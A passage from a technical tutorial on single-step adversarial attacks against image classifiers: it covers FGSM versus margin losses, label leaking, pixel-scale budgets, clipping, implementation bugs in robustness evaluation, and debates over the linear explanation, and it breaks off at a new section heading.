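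The two gaps give very different distances on a confident network, because softmax flattens out. Suppose there are two classes, the logits are linear in x, and the true class leads by m logits. The true distance to the boundary is m/‖u_j‖*, but linearising the probabilities gives sinh(m)/‖u_j‖*. This estimate is 1.8 times too large at m = 2, where p_y is 0.88, and about 1,100 times too large at m = 10. With two classes, the error doesn't matter to an attacker who rescales the step to a fixed budget.

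With more than two classes, linearising the probabilities instead of the logits can make the attacker choose the wrong rival class. Suppose the true class leads rival A by 10 logits and rival B by 13, and the gradients of these gaps, u_A and u_B, are orthogonal with ℓ2 norms of 5 and 20. If the logits are linear, A's boundary is 2 away and B's is only 0.65 away. Linearising the probabilities gives estimated distances of about 2,200 for A and 4,100 for B, so the attacker heads for A. The ranking is wrong because A's probability is about 20 times B's, which outweighs B's steeper slope.

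Limited numerical precision can also distort the loss gradient of a confident network. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the combined probability of the other classes falls below about 0.00000006, when the true class leads by about 17 logits. The true class's term in g, (p_y − 1)∇z_y, then becomes zero, and taking the sign of the remaining sum does not restore it. The logit gap avoids this problem because its gradient contains no probabilities.

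For softmax regression, the logit version of the attack is exact, but FGSM is not. The logit gap between the true class and any one rival class is a linear function of δ, so one step per rival finds a misclassification whenever some perturbation within the budget causes one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) prove this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* for their MultiTargeted attack, which targets each rival's logit gap in turn.

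They also measured how often an attack succeeds when it always follows whichever rival class currently has the highest logit. They drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes and one input coordinate, and attacked each from two random starting points. When an adversarial example existed, this simpler attack found one 96.2% of the time, while MultiTargeted always found one. The simpler attack's success rate fell to 92.4% when only one of the two rivals was within reach, because from some starting points it moved towards the unreachable one.

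Robey and colleagues extend part of this result to arbitrary networks. If an attacker finds the true maximum of z_j − z_y over all rival classes j and all allowed perturbations, a positive value gives an adversarial example, and a negative one proves that none exists. Maximising cross-entropy gives no such guarantee. But proving that no adversarial example exists requires the true maximum, which a single linear step is not guaranteed to find on a deep network.

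### The cost of checking every rival

The full margin attack needs about K backward passes, while FGSM needs one. This is practical for the ten digits of MNIST. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack needs about a thousand passes per image, as many as a long iterative attack.

Attackers usually avoid this computation by choosing the rival with the highest logit after the forward pass and backpropagating only from that rival's z_j − z_y, known as the margin loss. One step then takes as much computation as FGSM, but the rival with the highest logit is not always the nearest. In the example with rivals A and B, an ℓ2 budget of 1 lets the attacker gain 20 logits against B's gap of 13, but only 5 against A's gap of 10, so an attacker who chooses A for its higher logit fails. As a compromise, Gowal and colleagues suggest attacking only the few highest-scoring rivals.

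### What Huang and colleagues measured

Huang and colleagues compared three attacks on ordinary networks. Adv_Alpha is the margin attack on probabilities with an ℓ2 step, Adv_Loss is the ℓ2 gradient step, and Adv_Loss_Sign is the FGSM direction. They scaled all three perturbations to an ℓ2 size of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

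| Network | No attack | Adv_Loss_Sign | Adv_Loss | Adv_Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, MNIST | 97.7 | 28.7 | 20.1 | 7.4 |
| Two hidden layers with dropout, MNIST | 98.2 | 44.0 | 32.1 | 19.3 |
| LeNet, an early convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1 | 80.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Nine-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Adv_Loss and Adv_Alpha use the same norm, so the difference in accuracy between them comes from linearising the gap instead of the loss. That difference is 13 percentage points on both of the small networks, but only 2 on LeNet and 1 on the CIFAR-10 network. Huang and colleagues call Adv_Alpha "consistently, but slightly, more effective", which fits the convolutional networks better than the small ones. On the plain two-layer network, Adv_Alpha left barely a third as many images correctly classified as Adv_Loss did. The advantage almost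 disappeared on two-layer networks trained on adversarial examples. In one case, accuracy was 84.4% under Adv_Loss and 83.6% under Adv_Alpha.

Adv_Loss_Sign and Adv_Loss use the same gradient and differ only in the shape of the step. On LeNet, that makes a difference of 29 points, compared with 2 points from changing the linearised quantity. The claim that these attacks are stronger than FGSM therefore depends heavily on how Huang and colleagues measured perturbation size.

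### Comparing steps across norms

An ℓ2 comparison puts the sign step at a disadvantage, because the ℓ2 gradient step is by construction the best one for its Euclidean length. The four-coordinate gradient g = (3, −4, 2, 1) shows how the order depends on the measure:

| Direction of the step | Predicted gain per unit of ℓ2 length | Predicted gain per unit of max norm |
|---|---|---|
| sign(g) | 5 | 10 |
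| g | 5.48 | 7.5 |

In general, a sign step that changes all d pixels by the same amount gains ‖g‖₁/√d per unit of ℓ2 length, while the ℓ2 gradient step gains ‖g‖₂. The sign step's relative efficiency is

‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂)

This ratio equals 1 when all the slopes have the same magnitude and falls to 1/√d when a single pixel has almost all the slope. If the entries of g look like draws from a Gaussian with mean zero, the ratio is about 0.8, because their average magnitude is √(2/π) times their root mean square. Adv_Loss_Sign at ℓ2 size 1.5 then raises the linearised loss only as much as Adv_Loss at size 1.2.

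The handicap grows when the gradient is concentrated in a small part of the image. If a tenth of the pixels had Gaussian slopes and the rest had tiny non-zero ones, the ratio would be about 0.25, because most of the sign step's length would go to pixels that hardly matter. Huang and colleagues don't report these ratios, so we don't know how much of the 29-point difference on LeNet comes from the handicap.

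Under a max-norm budget, the ℓ2 step is at a disadvantage instead, and by a larger margin. A sign step of ℓ2 size 1.5 on 784 pixels changes each pixel by 1.5/28 ≈ 0.054, while an ℓ2 gradient step of the same length changes some pixels much more. If the gradient's entries were Gaussian, the largest of the 784 would typically be about 3.3 times their root mean square, so the largest pixel change would be about 0.18. Scaled down to a max norm of 0.054, the ℓ2 step would have less than 40% of FGSM's predicted gain.

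The conversion also shows that these perturbations are small by the standards of max-norm attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which is an ℓ2 size of 7 if every pixel changes by that amount, nearly five times the size in the table. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues cropped the images to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values each, or 2,352 values in total. An ℓ2 size of 0.5 spread evenly over these is about 0.010 per value, or 2.6 of the 256 brightness levels, whereas later work on CIFAR-10 commonly allows a change of 8 levels.

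The results thus support a narrower claim than the original one, that at equal ℓ2 size both the ℓ2 gradient step and the ℓ2 margin step do more damage than the FGSM direction. They do not show which attack is stronger under a max-norm budget, the constraint for which FGSM is designed. Huang and colleagues derive the margin step that should be compared with FGSM under that constraint, δ = ε sign(v_j), but their experiments use only the ℓ2 version.

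### Later comparisons of cross-entropy and margin losses

Most later comparisons use many signed steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss perform equally well on most models, and that the margin loss is slightly better on some. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack. The margin loss beat cross-entropy with both 10 and 100 steps, and the gap in probabilities worked better than the gap in logits.

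Xie and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 100 steps at a fixed max-norm budget on 29 networks trained to resist attack. On all 18 networks that classify CIFAR-10 or its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, the logit gap reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy did, by 0.1 to 5.4 points. On ImageNet, cross-entropy was stronger than the logit gap for 3 of the 11 networks, but never by more than about 0.2 points. The probability gap to the most likely rival class was the strongest loss on all 29 networks. Huang and colleagues linearised the same quantity in 2015, except that they searched all the rival classes for the nearest one.

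That result seems to conflict with the poor distances that the probability gap gives on confident networks. A fixed step size removes part of the problem, because the attack then needs only a direction. Xie and colleagues attribute the advantage to the softmax denominator, which contains every logit, so all rival classes influence the attack and the leading one gets extra weight.

The choice of loss should matter more for a single-step attack than for an iterative one. Sriramanan and colleagues point out that the first gradient may lead towards a class that is out of reach while another class is within the budget. A single-step attack cannot recover from this, but an iterative attack might, especially from a new random start.

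The closest later work on a single step is Li and Yu's *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022). To make training examples, they start from a random point within the budget and take one signed step on the logit gap. They report stronger attacks and more robust trained networks, but their attack also maximises a second term, which measures how far the loss departs from its linear approximation, so the improvement can't be credited to the margin loss alone. A clean test would change only the loss, running FGSM and the signed margin step on the same fixed networks at the same ε.

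Even that test might not show that one loss is better in general. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), no single loss performs equally well across different robust models, and an attacker should tune the choice of loss like the step size. With single-step attacks, an evaluator can try both losses using only two gradients per image, taking one step on cross-entropy and one on the margin loss, and count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after each. The measured robust accuracy is then no higher than with the stronger of the two attacks alone.

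## Choosing the label, the budget and the clipping

The attacker needs a label to compute either loss, and also has to choose ε and a rule that keeps pixel values valid. Two evaluators who both report "FGSM at ε = 8" can differ in all three settings, and then their figures measure different things.

### Four labels for one step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, on adversarial examples and compared single-step attacks that use different labels. Let L(x, k) be the cross-entropy for input x with class k as the label, and let ŷ be the network's prediction for x.

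| Name in the paper | Label | δ |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | true class y | ε sign(∇L(x, y)) |
| FGSM-pred | predicted class ŷ | ε sign(∇L(x, ŷ)) |
| step rnd. | random class t | −ε sign(∇L(x, t)) |
| step l.l. | least likely class t | −ε sign(∇L(x, t)) |

The sign is positive when the perturbation should move the prediction away from the label and negative when it should move the prediction toward it. If there are only two classes, the prediction is correct and the target is the wrong class, all four formulas give the same δ, because raising one class's probability lowers the other's.

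FGSM and FGSM-pred differ only on images that the network misclassifies, because the true and predicted labels are otherwise the same. FGSM pushes a misclassified image further from its true class, while FGSM-pred pushes it away from the wrong predicted label and may accidentally correct the error.

A targeted step follows −∇L(x, t) = ∇z_t − Σ p_k ∇z_k, summed over all classes. In the earlier three-class example, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the direction for the least likely class is

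−0.665 ∇z₁ − 0.245 ∇z₂ + 0.910 ∇z₃

FGSM's direction contains +0.245 ∇z₂ instead. The least-likely step therefore works against the second class, the closest to overtaking the true one. It has one advantage on confident networks, which is that its weight on the true class approaches −1 as p_y approaches 1, while FGSM's approaches 0.

The evidence is mixed on which step is the strongest attack. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that FGSM is stronger than the random and least-likely steps, both on a normally trained network and on networks trained with each of the three. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also calls the least-likely step weak and targets the most confusing wrong class instead. However, Kurakin and colleagues report error rates on an undefended Inception v3 of 63–69% for FGSM and 69–73% for the least-likely step.

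Targeting the least likely class also produces more serious errors. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) chose the least likely class to get mistakes such as a dog labelled as an airplane.

### When the attack gives away the label

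FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbed image can reveal that label. A network trained on many such images can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking and found it on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images that two adversarially trained networks classified correctly, with ε measured on the 0–255 pixel scale.

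| Step used in training and testing | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

At ε = 8, FGSM raised the first network's accuracy by 12.1 points. The network misclassified 23.4% of images without the attack, so the attack must have corrected more than half of those errors.

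By their definition, a label has leaked on an image if the network classifies it correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when the corresponding attack does not. This can happen even if accuracy under attack is no higher than accuracy on clean images. They re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained adversarially and found the most leaks, 79 among 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. The attack caused many more than 79 errors, which hid the effect.

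Kurakin and colleagues advise against evaluating with FGSM or any other single-step attack that uses the true label, and suggest using the predicted label instead. This changes δ only on images that the network already misclassifies. An evaluator can get the same robust accuracy by counting those images as errors without attacking them, which is legitimate because δ = 0 is within every budget. Neither method strengthens the attack on the remaining images, where the predicted label is the true one and leaves the same trace.

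Their other suggestion is to maximise the cross-entropy between the network's full output distributions before and after the perturbation. A single gradient step from x doesn't work here, because the gradient at x is −Σ p_k ∇ln p_k = −Σ ∇p_k, which is zero since the probabilities add up to 1. The attacker would first have to move away from x, for example with the small random step that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) takes before computing the gradient.

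It is uncertain whether networks really infer the true label from the perturbation. In support of this explanation, training on FGSM-pred gave an FGSM accuracy of only 42.0% at ε = 4, compared with 82.8% after training on FGSM and 39.0% without adversarial training. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy when the attack had no access to true labels. Its measurements suggest another cause. After single-step training, the gradients at clean and perturbed images become uncorrelated, or even slightly opposed, so a step along the clean gradient can lower the loss. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* also found that networks trained on the least-likely step, which never uses the true label, were more accurate under FGSM than on clean images. Label leaking and misleading gradients may both contribute.

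Current practice does not follow the advice against using the true label. AttackBench (Cinà and colleagues) gives every attack the dataset's own label, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also defines the attacker's loss with the true label. This does little harm in their setting because their accuracy curves start at clean accuracy and can only fall, and because most of the attacks they test are iterative. Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking vanishes for iterative attacks. The advice still matters for anyone who reports the raw accuracy on FGSM images alone.

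### Converting the budget between pixel scales

A budget of 8 is meaningful only if the evaluator states the pixel scale. Many networks take normalised inputs, (x − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of a colour channel over the training set. The table uses s = 0.25 as an example.

| Pixel scale | ε for a change of 8 levels | Real change if the code uses 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
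| 0 to 255 | 8 | 0.03 levels |
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 8 levels |
| −1 to 1 | 0.063 | 4 levels |
| Normalised, s = 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 levels |

An evaluator who applies 8/255 to normalised inputs therefore tests a quarter of the intended budget, and the network looks more robust than it is. Normalisation doesn't change the signs of the gradient, so FGSM still moves every pixel in the right direction. But the ℓ2 gradient step changes direction as well as size if the colour channels have different values of s, because after conversion back to pixels it is proportional to s²g instead of g. Making normalisation the first layer of the network avoids both problems, since the attack then works on pixels between 0 and 1.

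Within one paper, Kurakin and colleagues state their ImageNet budgets in levels but their MNIST budgets on the 0-to-1 scale. On that scale, ε = 0.3 equals 76.5 levels, nearly five times their largest ImageNet budget in the table above. Papernot and colleagues note that CleverHans leaves preprocessing to its users, and they ask users to report it with their results.

A budget can also be too large for a successful attack to be informative. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objects to the max-norm budgets used by DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. These were 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual 0.031, and up to 0.6 elsewhere. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so an error no longer shows that the network is fragile.

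### Clipping and rounding

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues enforce the budget and the legal pixel range with one formula. On the 0-to-1 scale, each perturbed value x′ becomes

min(1, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

After one FGSM step from x, only clipping to the range 0 to 1 can change the result. Clipping to within ε of x matters when the attack starts from a random point or takes several steps.

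Clipping is optional in CleverHans, according to Papernot and colleagues. Without it, an attack may give a black pixel a value of −0.03, which no ordinary image file can hold, so the success rate includes images that the attacker could not submit. With an ℓ2 budget, however, clipping leaves part of the budget unused that could have gone toward larger changes to other pixels.

The clipping limits must match the pixel scale. If pixels are normalised with m = 0.5 and s = 0.25, legal values run from −2 to 2. Code that clips them to between 0 and 1 turns every pixel darker than mid-grey into mid-grey and reduces every pixel brighter than 0.75 on the original 0-to-1 scale to 0.75. The network may then fail because of the clipping, and the evaluator will wrongly attribute the failure to the attack.

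Saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds each value to a whole level. If ε is a whole number of levels, this rounding doesn't change the FGSM result, because adding ε to a whole number or subtracting ε from it gives another whole number. If ε = 0.03, which is 7.65 levels, rounding to the nearest level gives a change of 8, slightly over the budget, while rounding towards the original value gives 7.

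Rounding does more harm to ℓ2 steps on large images. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, gives a root mean square change of 0.33 levels. If the changes follow a Gaussian distribution, rounding erases about 87% of them. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) therefore defines an adversarial example as an image whose pixel levels are already whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner ignore this requirement during optimisation, round afterwards and report success rates for the rounded images. When rounding breaks an attack, they repair it by changing one pixel at a time. *DMS* (2024) instead uses the loss gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, though the attacker must then check that no pixel exceeds the budget.

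### Why a larger budget can do less damage

For the strongest possible attack, accuracy can't rise with ε, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. But a single-step attack tries only one perturbation of the full size, which may be less effective than a shorter one in the same direction.

The least-likely step had this problem on undefended networks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*:

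| Undefended network | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Deeper version | 78.7 | 33.5 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

Accuracy on Inception v3 rises by 2.3 points between ε = 8 and ε = 16. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The deeper network has the same pattern.

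Curvature can produce such a rise. Suppose that the loss of a ten-class network, t levels along the FGSM step, is 0.4 + 0.5t − 0.031t². The linear approximation keeps only the first two terms and predicts a loss of 8.4 at t = 16. The actual loss at t = 8 is 2.42, which is above ln 10, so the label must be wrong. By t = 16 the step has gone past the region where the network errs, and the loss is 0.46, which is below ln 2, so the label must be right.

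At still larger budgets, accuracy falls for a different reason, which Kurakin and colleagues identify as noise that destroys the picture for people as well. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and then dropped to almost zero at ε = 128, where the noise had this effect.

A common test for bugs is to check that a larger budget always increases the attack's success rate, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A correct single-step attack can fail this test because of this rise in accuracy. To separate curvature from a bug, the evaluator can try the same direction at a fixed series of sizes up to ε and count the image as misclassified if any of them works. Accuracy can then no longer rise with ε, and the procedure needs extra forward passes but no new gradient.

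Searching over ε still tests only one direction for each image. Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful ε for each image, and with no upper limit, FGSM fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on 97.6% of images. A complete search would have reached 100%, because an unlimited budget allows any image to be changed into a picture of another class.

### Implementation faults and their symptoms

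Many faults make an attack weaker without stopping the program, and the result looks like a robust network.

| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout left on | Results change from run to run | Compute g twice for one image; the two should match |
| Batch normalisation in training mode | δ depends on the other images in the batch | Attack an image alone and in a batch |
| Saturated softmax | δ is zero and accuracy stays at its clean level for every ε | Count the gradients that are exactly zero |
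| Wrong sign | Accuracy rises above its clean level on an ordinary network | Check that g·δ is positive, or negative for a target label |
| Wrong pixel scale | The attack is weak at every ε | Measure the largest change in levels |
| Wrong clipping limits | Accuracy falls even at ε = 0 | Run the attack with ε = 0; the image should not change |

Dropout switches off random units during training. If it stays on during the attack, the attacker computes the gradient of one random sub-network and tests the perturbation on another. Batch normalisation in training mode rescales each layer's signals by the mean and variance of the current batch, so perturbing one image alters the outputs for all the others. In many libraries, the forward passes also update the stored averages, which can change the network's accuracy on clean images. Putting the network into evaluation mode before computing the gradient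 prevents these problems.

In 16-bit arithmetic, saturation can make the whole loss gradient zero, because the probabilities of the other classes also round to zero. Here too, using the logit gap avoids the problem. So does using a target label, because the gradient of its loss stays large when the network is confident.

A wrong sign and label leaking both push accuracy above its clean level. Running the attack on a network without adversarial training tells them apart, because a correct attack should lower that network's accuracy sharply.

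Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automate some of these checks. One indicator flags an image if its input gradient is zero or the software can't compute it. Another samples 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image and flags the image if the loss at those points differs from the original loss by 10% or more on average, which can expose a randomised network.

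Carlini's critique of DEEPSEC illustrates how large the errors can be. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM fooled its MNIST network 30.4% of the time at ε = 0.3, while Carlini's own implementation fooled the same network 66% of the time. Sixteen runs of DEEPSEC's code gave a mean of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. FGSM itself is deterministic, so such a wide spread suggests randomness in the network, the code or the choice of images.

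He also found a counting error in DEEPSEC, which tested defences only on perturbed images that had already fooled an undefended network. This made the single least-likely step look stronger than its iterative version against one defence. The single step fooled the defended network on 39% of 134 images, and the iterative attack on 16.3% of 1,000. Out of 1,000 original attempts each, the single step had succeeded about 52 times and the iterative attack 163 times.

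Running an established library's FGSM on the same network and images would have exposed the weak implementation. Results for complicated attacks can vary widely between libraries. Cinà and colleagues found that one iterative attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another on their measure of closeness to the best known perturbations. But the AttackBench results for FGSM were similar across five libraries, so a large discrepancy with any of them is a reason to suspect the new code.

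## Judging whether one linear step is enough

A correctly implemented single-step attack still relies on one gradient, taken at x, to approximate the loss between x and x + δ. The attack falls short only if another perturbation within the budget would raise the loss much more, so it can still be effective when the loss rises by much more or much less than the gradient predicts.

### Why many small changes can be enough

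With d weights of average magnitude m, FGSM shifts a linear score by εmd, about √d times as far as random noise of the same size typically does. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with such noise was a weak defence. Their maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples after training on MNIST digits with random noise, compared with 89.4% without it.

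A larger input does not by itself make a classifier more vulnerable. If we replace each pixel with four copies and give each copy a quarter of the original weight, d quadruples and m falls to a quarter, so the score and its worst-case shift stay the same. The argument therefore needs an assumption about how the weights scale with d, such as the initialisation rule from which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived √d growth.

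Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compare random noise with the smallest adversarial perturbation by the ratio of their lengths. Let r be the ℓ2 distance from an input x with d dimensions to the nearest decision boundary. A random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/√d towards that boundary, so if the boundary is flat, random noise must be about √d times as long as r to cross it. That factor is about 400 for an ImageNet photograph. An attacker who can choose the best perturbation from a random m-dimensional subspace needs a length of only about √(d/m) times r, which is ten times r when m is a hundredth of d.

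Their measurements on four image classifiers of the time agree with the formula to within 10% on average, for subspaces with as few as d/100 dimensions. For a single random direction, their proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 5d times r, or about 750,000 times r for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The requirement is much weaker for subspaces of d/1000 dimensions, and two-dimensional slices through the boundaries suggested that the curvature was low enough to meet it. A single-step attack can fail even when the boundary is perfectly flat, because the gradient at x may not point towards it.

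### What one step achieved in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM against several ordinary models:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on errors |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% on wrong labels |

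The units of an RBF (radial basis function) network respond only to inputs near a stored centre, so the model is far from linear. It made fewer errors than the other models, and its confidence in those errors was close to zero, compared with an average of 60.6% on unaltered digits. Averaging models helped little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples when the attack used the whole ensemble's gradient, and 87.9% when it used only one member's.

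These values of ε are large. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this by noting that the pixels are nearly all black or white and that people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, they applied ε after preprocessing that gives the data a standard deviation of about 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots the ten logits of a maxout network as one image, a handwritten 4, is moved along its FGSM direction. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong labels stayed the same over a wide range of ε. Straight segments are expected because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction. Their length is informative, though the plot covers only one image.

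With a large budget ε, FGSM can succeed even if the linear approximation is poor, though Goodfellow and colleagues treat its success as evidence that networks behave linearly. Suppose the score is linear, all its slopes have the same magnitude, and the attacker gets a share q of the signs wrong. The step then achieves a fraction 1 − 2q of the greatest possible shift. If a perfect step would change the label at ε = 0.05, a step at ε = 0.25 needs only a fifth of its greatest possible shift, so it still works with up to 40% of the signs wrong.

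Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison of wrong labels is more specific evidence. They made FGSM examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax regression model and an RBF network. When both models in a pair erred, the maxout network chose the same wrong class as softmax regression 84.6% of the time and the same wrong class as the RBF network 54.3% of the time. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, two models would agree about 11% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same data all resemble the linear classifier for that data, but they say this does not explain all the shared errors.

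### The right direction with the wrong value

In binary logistic regression, FGSM finds the best step within the budget, but the linear approximation can still predict the resulting loss badly. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and the budget lets FGSM shift it by 4, to −2. The loss starts at ln(1 + e⁻²) = 0.127, and its slope with respect to the shift is σ(−2) = 0.119. The linear approximation therefore predicts a loss of about 0.60 after the step, while the actual loss is ln(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13.

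| Estimate of the loss after the step | Value |
|---|---|
| Linear approximation | 0.604 |
| With the second-order term added | 1.444 |
| True loss | 2.127 |

The perturbation changes the label, although the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.604, which is below ln 2 and would mean the image is still correctly classified. The approximation underestimates the loss because the gradient grows to more than seven times its original length between the original image and the perturbed one, from 0.119w to 0.881w (for the label y = −1). The gradient's direction never changes, so the attacker needs to compute it only once to find a perturbation that raises the loss as much as the budget allows.

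For cross-entropy, g·δ should be expected to underestimate the rise in loss. Wherever the logits are linear in x, the loss is convex in x, so it rises by at least g·δ. If the measured rise is smaller than g·δ, the logits are not linear between x and x + δ.

### When curvature spoils the direction

The next term of the Taylor expansion describes how the gradient itself changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀHδ

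The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i changes as pixel j increases. An attacker rarely needs to compute H, because Hδ is approximately the gradient at x + δ minus the gradient at x, and computing this difference takes only one more backward pass.

For a given direction, the linear term grows in proportion to ε and the second-order term in proportion to ε². If curvature cancels 10% of the predicted rise in loss when ε is 2 brightness levels, it cancels 40% at 8 levels and 80% at 16. One step can therefore be enough for a small ε but inadequate for a larger one on the same network.

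Curvature along the gradient step changes how much that step raises the loss, and curvature in other directions can make a different step better. Suppose changing two pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ gives a loss of L(x) + δ₁ + ½hδ₂², and the ℓ2 budget is 1. The gradient at x is (1, 0), so the ℓ2 gradient step is also (1, 0), and it raises the loss by 1, exactly as the linear approximation predicts. If h is at most 1, no other step does better. If h = 4, the step (0.25, 0.97) raises the loss by 2.125. The linear approximation misses this step because the second pixel affects the loss only through curvature, which the gradient at x doesn't measure.

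FGSM finds the maximum loss within the budget if no entry of the gradient changes sign there, even if the entries change greatly in size. Moving any pixel in the FGSM direction then raises the loss, whatever the values of the other pixels. Logistic regression meets this condition at every ε. On other models, an evaluator can recompute the gradient at x + δ. If some entries have changed sign, moving those pixels back a little would raise the loss, so the FGSM result isn't the maximum. If all the signs match, a better perturbation may still exist elsewhere within the budget.

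An ℓ2 step has a guarantee that doesn't require a Hessian. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) show in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that the relative error of the predicted change is no larger than the largest relative change in the gradient within the step's length. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its original length, the step produces at least 90% of the predicted change. No step of that length can produce more than 110%, so the attacker gets at least about 82% of the best possible result.

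### Whether many small kinks refute the linear explanation

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits of such a network are exactly linear within each region of input space where the same units are active, and they have a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every kink along a straight line. They used it to test the assumption that an image and its FGSM example lie in the same linear region.

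That assumption failed because the lines crossed many regions. On ordinary networks, the FGSM line typically crossed more regions per unit of distance than a line in a random direction. In one set of results, the median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the images ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. For about a quarter of the images, the FGSM line crossed regions no more often than a random one. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin had already disputed the theoretical side of that explanation in 2016.

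The number of kinks is a poor measure of how far a network departs from linearity, because a wide network can have many kinks that each change the gradient very little. In a network with random weights, 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units, a step of ℓ2 length 1 from an image of ℓ2 length 28 switches about 1.1% of the units on or off. That makes more than 100 kinks, but by a rough calculation the gradient changes by only about 15% of its length. Doubling the number of units would double the number of kinks, but the gradient would still change by about 15%.

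Sotoudeh and Thakur anticipate this defence and accept that the gradient needs to be only reasonably constant along the line. They compared the gradient at the image with the gradients in the regions along the line and found a mean error above 250%. This is stronger evidence than the count of kinks, because it means the linear approximation predicts the values badly.

A mean error above 250% doesn't show that the direction was wrong. If the error is the length of the difference between the two gradients, divided by the length of the first, two gradients of equal length can't differ by more than 200%, even if they point in opposite directions. A mean above 250% therefore requires some gradients to have grown longer along the way. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the first gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is the loss gradient. For logistic regression with a margin of 2 and a shift of 4, the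 loss gradient has a mean error of about 320% by the same measure, but FGSM is still optimal. Counting how many gradient signs stay the same along the line would be a better test of FGSM.

They also found that networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines, so the more robust networks were also more linear. This is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In a linear model, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the dual norm of its gradient, so a model with small gradients and large scores is robust. Linearity explains why a single step finds the nearby errors of an ordinary network, but whether there are any errors nearby depends on the size of the gradient relative to the score.

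### Theorems about networks with random weights

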